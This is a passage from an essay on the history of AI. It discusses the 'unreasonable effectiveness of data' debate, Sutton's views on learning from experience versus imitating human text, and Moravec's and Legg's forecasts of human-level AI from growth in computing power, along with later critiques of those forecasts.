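Stefano Mazzocchi had a better objection, which Daniel Tunkelang quoted on his blog, The Noisy Channel, in a post also titled *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. Mazzocchi argued that Google's success depended on links between pages, which are machine-readable structure added by people. Norvig replied in the comments that he and his co-authors had nothing against structure, and had written at length about extracting it from tables. If hundreds of millions of people already produce some kind of data, he wrote, using it is probably a better strategy than asking a few researchers to produce perfect data. Links are data of this kind, since people add them for their own purposes. Mazzocchi's example is therefore consistent with the co-authors' preference for data that people already produce, and refutes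 only the view that structure is useless, which they didn't hold.

Duncan Hull, who worked with biomedical data, raised the most lasting objections in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Google* (2009). He wanted the word "often" inserted into the sentence about simple models. He pointed out that most scientists have no search logs to mine and, at the time, could read little more than the abstracts of the medical literature, because the full articles were behind paywalls. He also thought that careful annotation, such as biologists' shared models of metabolism, was worth its high price. The 2012 breakthrough in computer vision supported his view of annotation, since it depended on more than a million ImageNet photographs that paid workers had labelled by hand.

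Google itself used both approaches. Sopek had wished Google would ask site owners to mark up their contact details in a standard format and promise to use the markup. Six weeks later Google was reading one such format, RDFa, and Idehen (2009), an advocate of linked data, called this "simply huge" on a mailing list.

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira warn against a "false dichotomy" between a "deep" approach, with hand-coded grammars and ontologies, and a "statistical" one that counts n-grams. A researcher has to choose a language for representing knowledge, a way of building a model in it, and a way of drawing conclusions, and can mix these freely. One system they describe used logical relations and 100 million web pages to work out which vegetables help prevent osteoporosis. It combined statements it found that kale is high in calcium and that calcium helps prevent the disease. The warning is sensible,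 but it is hard to reconcile with their slogan that simple models with a lot of data "invariably" beat more elaborate models with less, and readers understandably remembered the slogan.

### Which advice lasted

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" ends by advising researchers to learn from unlabelled data, to keep the data's detail rather than compress it into a model with a fixed set of parameters, and to build on existing words rather than "inventing new concepts with clusters of words". Only the advice about unlabelled data has held up well. A modern language model learns by predicting the next word of ordinary text, so each word serves as a label that nobody had to add, as "then" and "than" did for Banko and Brill.

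The rest went wrong because a table of phrases can't generalize. If the corpus contains "the linguist resigned" but not "the grammarian resigned", the table has no information about the second phrase. A neural language model turns each word into a list of numbers, which it adjusts during training, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. What the model learns about "linguist" then carries over to "grammarian". These numbers are abstract representations that have no names in any human language, and Halevy and colleagues had warned that such representations are hard to learn and tend to lose information. The alternative was already known, because Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had published a neural language model in 2003.

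In 2017, Chen Sun, Abhinav Shrivastava and colleagues returned to the essay's theme in computer vision with *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*. They noted that networks and processors had grown for five years while the standard training set still had about a million images. They trained on 300 million, with automatic labels that were often wrong. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, as Banko and Brill had found for text, and large networks gained more from the extra images than small ones did. Counting n-grams takes little computation per word, but a bigger network needs more computation for every example, so from then on researchers who wanted the full benefit of more data also needed more computation.

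Data has since become scarcer than computation, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Sutton argue that AI developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will. They propose using computation to make new data. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The checker supplies the right answers, so more computation produces more labelled examples. Sutton had complained in 2016 that this was not true of supervised learning.

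### Is human writing human knowledge?

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) and Sutton agree that hand annotation doesn't scale, but they disagree about the value of text that people write for their own purposes. Halevy and colleagues tell researchers to trust that language "has already evolved words for the important concepts". Silver and Sutton think it "highly unlikely" that human language is the best medium for thought. They write that a program that learned to reason from the human texts of 300 years ago might have used Newton's physics, and could have gone further only through contact with the real world.

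In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton granted that language models use massive computation and called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson. But he said they also incorporate a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. His deeper complaint is that text records what a person did in a situation but not whether it worked. A program that acts and receives a reward can find out that it was wrong, while he thinks one that imitates has no goal and no truth to check itself against.

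Patel replied that language models could be the starting point. A program that already gets some answers right can learn from reward, and models that began as imitators had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is more like computation than like learning how the physical world behaves. That may be true, but his article with Silver, published months earlier, cites AlphaProof as its first evidence that learning from experience works. If mathematics counts as evidence when a program learns from a proof checker, it should also count when that program began as a language model.

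Sutton said that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because people get locked into it. The history of Go programs partly supports him. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol had first learned from human games, and in 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version by 100 games to 0. But DeepMind also got its first victory by using human games, and it was still able to drop them afterwards.

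The best argument for language models is that pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, is a general method that scales. Nobody writes grammar rules into it, and the same program can learn from French, legal contracts or computer code. Training on text doesn't rule out options the way hand-written chess rules discard moves, and later training can change whatever the model learned. Patel defended a version of this argument a week after the interview, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), arguing that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it.

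Sutton could reply that imitation narrows what a program tries. Reinforcement learning can reward only the actions a program takes, and a program that has learned to write like people may almost never produce an idea that no person would have had. It would then miss the queen sacrifice because it was unlikely to try it, rather than because a rule excluded it. But a program that starts from random actions in an open-ended task may never receive any reward to learn from. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning did not extend from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world, and that human data offered a way around this.

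AlphaProof can't settle the question, because it started from human proofs. A decisive experiment would give two programs the same tasks and the same growing amount of computation, but pretrain only one of them on human text. The tasks would need feedback from the physical world, such as finding a stronger material, since Sutton discounts mathematics. The program without pretraining could still read if that helped it earn reward, but nobody would train it to imitate what it read. Sutton's position implies that this program would fall behind at first and then overtake the other. If it only catches up, human text was a useful head start that did no harm. If it never catches up, Sutton is wrong about language models. Silver may run something like half of this experiment. *Learning from experience* (2026) reports that he has left DeepMind to found a company on these ideas, Ineffable Intelligence,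 with about a billion dollars in initial funding.

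## Moravec's and Legg's forecasts from computing power

Like Sutton, Hans Moravec and Shane Legg relied on growth in computing power rather than growth in data. They mostly used it to predict when machines would match people, whereas Sutton uses it to argue about how researchers should work. But Moravec began by criticizing how researchers worked, more than forty years before Sutton's essay.

### Moravec and McCarthy in 1976

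In the early 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford, writing programs that judged depth from pairs of images. He recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow even for this. In May 1976 he argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that computers were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and that the lack of power was distorting research. He compared AI with early aviation. Flight with a weak engine is "heartbreakingly difficult", he wrote, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and designers can improve the wings once they have something in the air. He argued that AI researchers were instead looking for methods that needed less computation, with no evidence that such methods existed. He accused influential colleagues of "scientific snobbery" for wanting to discover the laws of intelligence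 first and for disdaining the idea that AI was a matter of engineering and scale.

Sutton makes a similar complaint, but Moravec's remedy was mainly more hardware. He sketched a network to connect huge numbers of small processors, and he expected that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy enough of them to match a person.

Moravec's adviser was John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy replied within three weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and he thought existing computers could reach it if somebody programmed them well enough. By Moravec's account, McCarthy used to joke that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In his reply, however, McCarthy conceded that the shortest path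 to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase in processing power.

McCarthy's best argument was that if Moravec was right, he should already have been able to demonstrate a brute-force solution to vision. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, and that a PDP-10 was 1.6 million times slower than human vision, which handles ten images a second. If both claims were true, a PDP-10 should be able to process one image fully in 160,000 seconds, or about two days. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

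The test shows that nobody had a working vision program, even a slow one. But finding a program can take far more computation than running it. The neural network behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision needs about a billion operations to classify a photograph, so a 1976 machine with enough memory could have done it in under half an hour. Training the network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the same machine about 16,000 years. McCarthy may have been right that existing computers could run a good vision program, but they could not have trained this network. Moravec made part of this argument in 1976, when he wrote that more computing power would let researchers compare rival schemes by experiment.

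Moravec later conceded in *ripples and puddles* (2000) that the view that hardware was already sufficient "can seem plausible for reasoning", but he called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

### From the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec gave his best-known estimate of the computing power a humanlike machine needs. He measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory.

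He started from the retina because biologists understand it unusually well and because robot vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. The retina is therefore worth

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

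The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it takes

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

The second step is much weaker than the first. Moravec scaled up by volume, which assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. He could have scaled by the number of neurons, as he had in the 1980s. The 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would lower his estimate to 1 million MIPS. Moravec switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but a larger neuron does not necessarily do more computing.

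Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the match supported his estimate. This is poor support, because he had no independent measure of Kasparov's efficiency and could have called 1/300 plausible too.

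### How the doubling time sets the date

By Moravec's account, AI programs had about 500 MIPS to work with in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS requires a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings, so the date depends heavily on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Years needed | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17.6 | about 2016 |
| 18 months | 26.4 | about 2024 |
| 24 months | 35.2 | about 2033 |

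Moravec's chart of computing power per $1,000, which Sutton later put on a slide, showed power doubling every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach the target "before 2030", which allows for slower growth than in the late 1990s.

If the brain estimate is a hundred times too high, the forecast date is only ten years too late, because a factor of a hundred is 6.6 doublings at 18 months each. Moravec's estimate rose from one trillion operations per second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, but his dates moved mainly because he changed his mind about who would pay. As Moravec tells it, he first imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, which would have taken about ten years, and then a supercomputer like those in the weapons laboratories,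 about twenty years off. By the mid-1980s neither looked likely, so he forecast when a $10,000 machine would have enough power, and later when a $1,000 one would.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

General computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990. Moravec argued that AI did not improve to match because researchers' programs ran at about 1 MIPS for the whole thirty years, as their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he gives the price of a typical AI machine as $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. By 1990 a 1 MIPS personal computer cost $1,000, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on the power available to their programs doubled every year, and soon machines were reading text, recognizing speech and driving across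 the country.

Chess is the best evidence for this explanation. Computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and chess programs went from terrible to world champion in forty years. The figures for speech also fit. Harpy, the winner of the 1976 DARPA evaluation, needed 28 million instructions to process each second of speech, which would have taken a 1-MIPS computer about half a minute.

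But data and methods also changed as computers got faster. One of Moravec's own examples, the speech recognizer Sphinx II, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers and used the statistical methods that Jelinek's group had helped to develop. Moravec doesn't try to separate the effects of computing power, data and better methods.

Moravec comes closest to Sutton on learning when he explains how the best method changes as computing power grows. At 1 MIPS, careful hand-crafting gives the best results. At 100 MIPS, programs have many parameters "that learning programs adjust better than the overburdened programmers". The first good programs for reading printed text, in the late 1980s, used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. As computing power passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned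 everything that way. Sutton describes the same shift in speech and vision. But in Moravec's account, hand-crafting was the right choice while computers were slow, and he doesn't suggest that it held anyone back.

### Legg's forecast and "the right algorithms"

In December 2009 Legg was working at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience at University College London. In a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years. He used speeds in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) from LINPACK, a benchmark in which a computer solves a large system of equations. Legg predicted that the fastest machine would reach about 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030.

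He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The main question was whether researchers could find "the right algorithms". More power would still help, because it makes algorithms easier to find and allows them to be less efficient. This combines McCarthy's view that ideas were missing with Moravec's view that fast machines help people find them.

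Legg looked for the algorithms partly in the brain. Neuroscientists had found signs that the brain uses temporal difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction using the one that follows. Sutton had developed this method for machines, and Legg recommended Sutton and Barto's textbook to a reader who asked what to study. Legg guessed that deep networks or similar models would fill the role of the cortex within ten years. His approach is largely compatible with Sutton's opposition to building in how people think they think, because Legg was borrowing ways of learning rather than human knowledge.

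Legg put the most likely year for human-level AGI at 2025 and the mean of his distribution at 2028, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. The mean is later because he gave substantial probability to the 2030s. Unlike Moravec, he showed no calculation leading from computing power to the date. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how he could be 90% confident when others with similar expertise, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. He said that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that they were quite likely a biased sample.

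Legg explained his reasoning more fully in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He had formed his view around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil persuaded him that both computation and data would grow exponentially for decades. "Highly scalable algorithms" would then become more and more valuable, so people would have a strong incentive to find them. Legg also worked out that in the 2020s researchers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

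This is very close to Sutton's 2015 slides, which also put computation and data side by side. But Legg was looking back over two decades, and his 2009 post doesn't mention growth in training data. When Patel brought up Sutton's essay, Legg agreed that language models would need search to be truly creative. He gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, but said he would not be surprised if it took longer, because research often runs into unexpected problems.

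### How the forecasts have done

Legg's first hardware prediction came true about two years late. The fastest computer of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, ran at 0.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, and Frontier, in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. His second prediction, 10²⁰ FLOPS, will almost certainly fail as measured by the LINPACK benchmark. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 list of the 500 fastest supercomputers with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), so the record would have to rise 45-fold in about three years. All 500 machines together total only a fifth of 10²⁰, as 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

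However, much of the newest hardware now goes into AI data centres instead of traditional supercomputers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity equals that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision used for AI training, so 100,000 of them reach 10²⁰, and companies have already built clusters of that size. These figures aren't directly comparable with LINPACK results, which require much higher precision. But low precision is good enough for AI, so the computing power Legg expected before 2030 arrived early.

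Computers have also reached Moravec's target, at least in speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at an official price of $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. It does about 105 trillion floating-point operations a second, and Moravec's target of 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions a second. The units differ, because an instruction can be any kind of step, while a graphics card reaches its top speed only by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. That suits image processing and neural networks, but not programs that make many separate decisions.

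Moravec estimated that a brain holds the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, and thought that computers would keep roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The RTX 5090 has about 32,000 megabytes, roughly 1/3,000 of his estimate for the brain.

Moravec had earlier forecast that about $1,000 would buy 10 trillion operations a second by the 2030s. The writer Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls this forecast "remarkably accurate". If anything it was too cautious, since in 2009 Legg was already describing a desktop computer with two graphics cards that ran at about 10 trillion floating-point operations a second.

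It is too early to judge the dates for AGI itself. Legg's most likely year, 2025, has passed, but his range runs to 2036.

### Does enough hardware give a date for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that forecasts of this kind cannot work. The date, he says, depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to spoil the prediction. Yudkowsky sets the argument in an imaginary conversation in 1988, in which Moravec expects human-level AI around 2010 because supercomputers would by then match the brain.

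Several readers objected that Moravec had not made the prediction Yudkowsky attributed to him. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted a passage in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Christiano took Moravec to be predicting major effects between those dates. Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, by 2038. Gwern added that hardware is a precondition, and that research can only really start once the computing power is available.

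Moravec's 1998 paper supports these readers. He thought that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial person when millions of real ones were available, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. He expected computers to match the last human strengths, such as social interaction, "within another half century", or by about 2048.

Yudkowsky was therefore wrong about what Moravec predicted, but right that knowing when computers will match the brain's speed doesn't tell us when AI will arrive. Moravec calculated the computing power needed to run a humanlike program, but not the power needed to train one. At his rate, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years, or about a billion seconds. A home computer that matched the brain's speed would also need thirty years to perform that many.

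Moravec saw a way around this. He predicted that factory computers with perhaps 1,000 times a robot's power would process large training sets and copy the results into huge numbers of robots. Such a computer would perform the same 10²³ operations in eleven days. This is roughly how AI companies work today. It undermines his reason for ruling out supercomputers, because an expensive machine is worth tying up if millions of people can use copies of what it learns.

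In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Shulman and Christiano also gave evidence on how much hardware matters compared with ideas. Shulman argued that hardware deserves the most attention in a forecast, because computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Christiano reported a comparison between Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, and a much later program. The later program could have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation, while later hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. This suggests that hardware mattered more, but Christiano added that no realistic amount of it would bring Fritz up to the standard of 2015 without better ideas.

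Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each algorithm improves with extra computation only up to a point, and that newer algorithms mostly raise that point. This explanation fits both results. If he is right, Legg's "right algorithms" are largely those that keep improving with more computing power, which are the methods Sutton tells researchers to look for.

Sutton's advice assumes only that computation will keep getting cheaper. It holds whether matching a brain takes 1 million MIPS or 100 million, and whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2060. But a researcher could learn little from Moravec's dates about what to work on. Somebody who accepted all of them in 1985 could reasonably have gone on hand-crafting programs until faster machines arrived, a habit Sutton wants researchers to give up.
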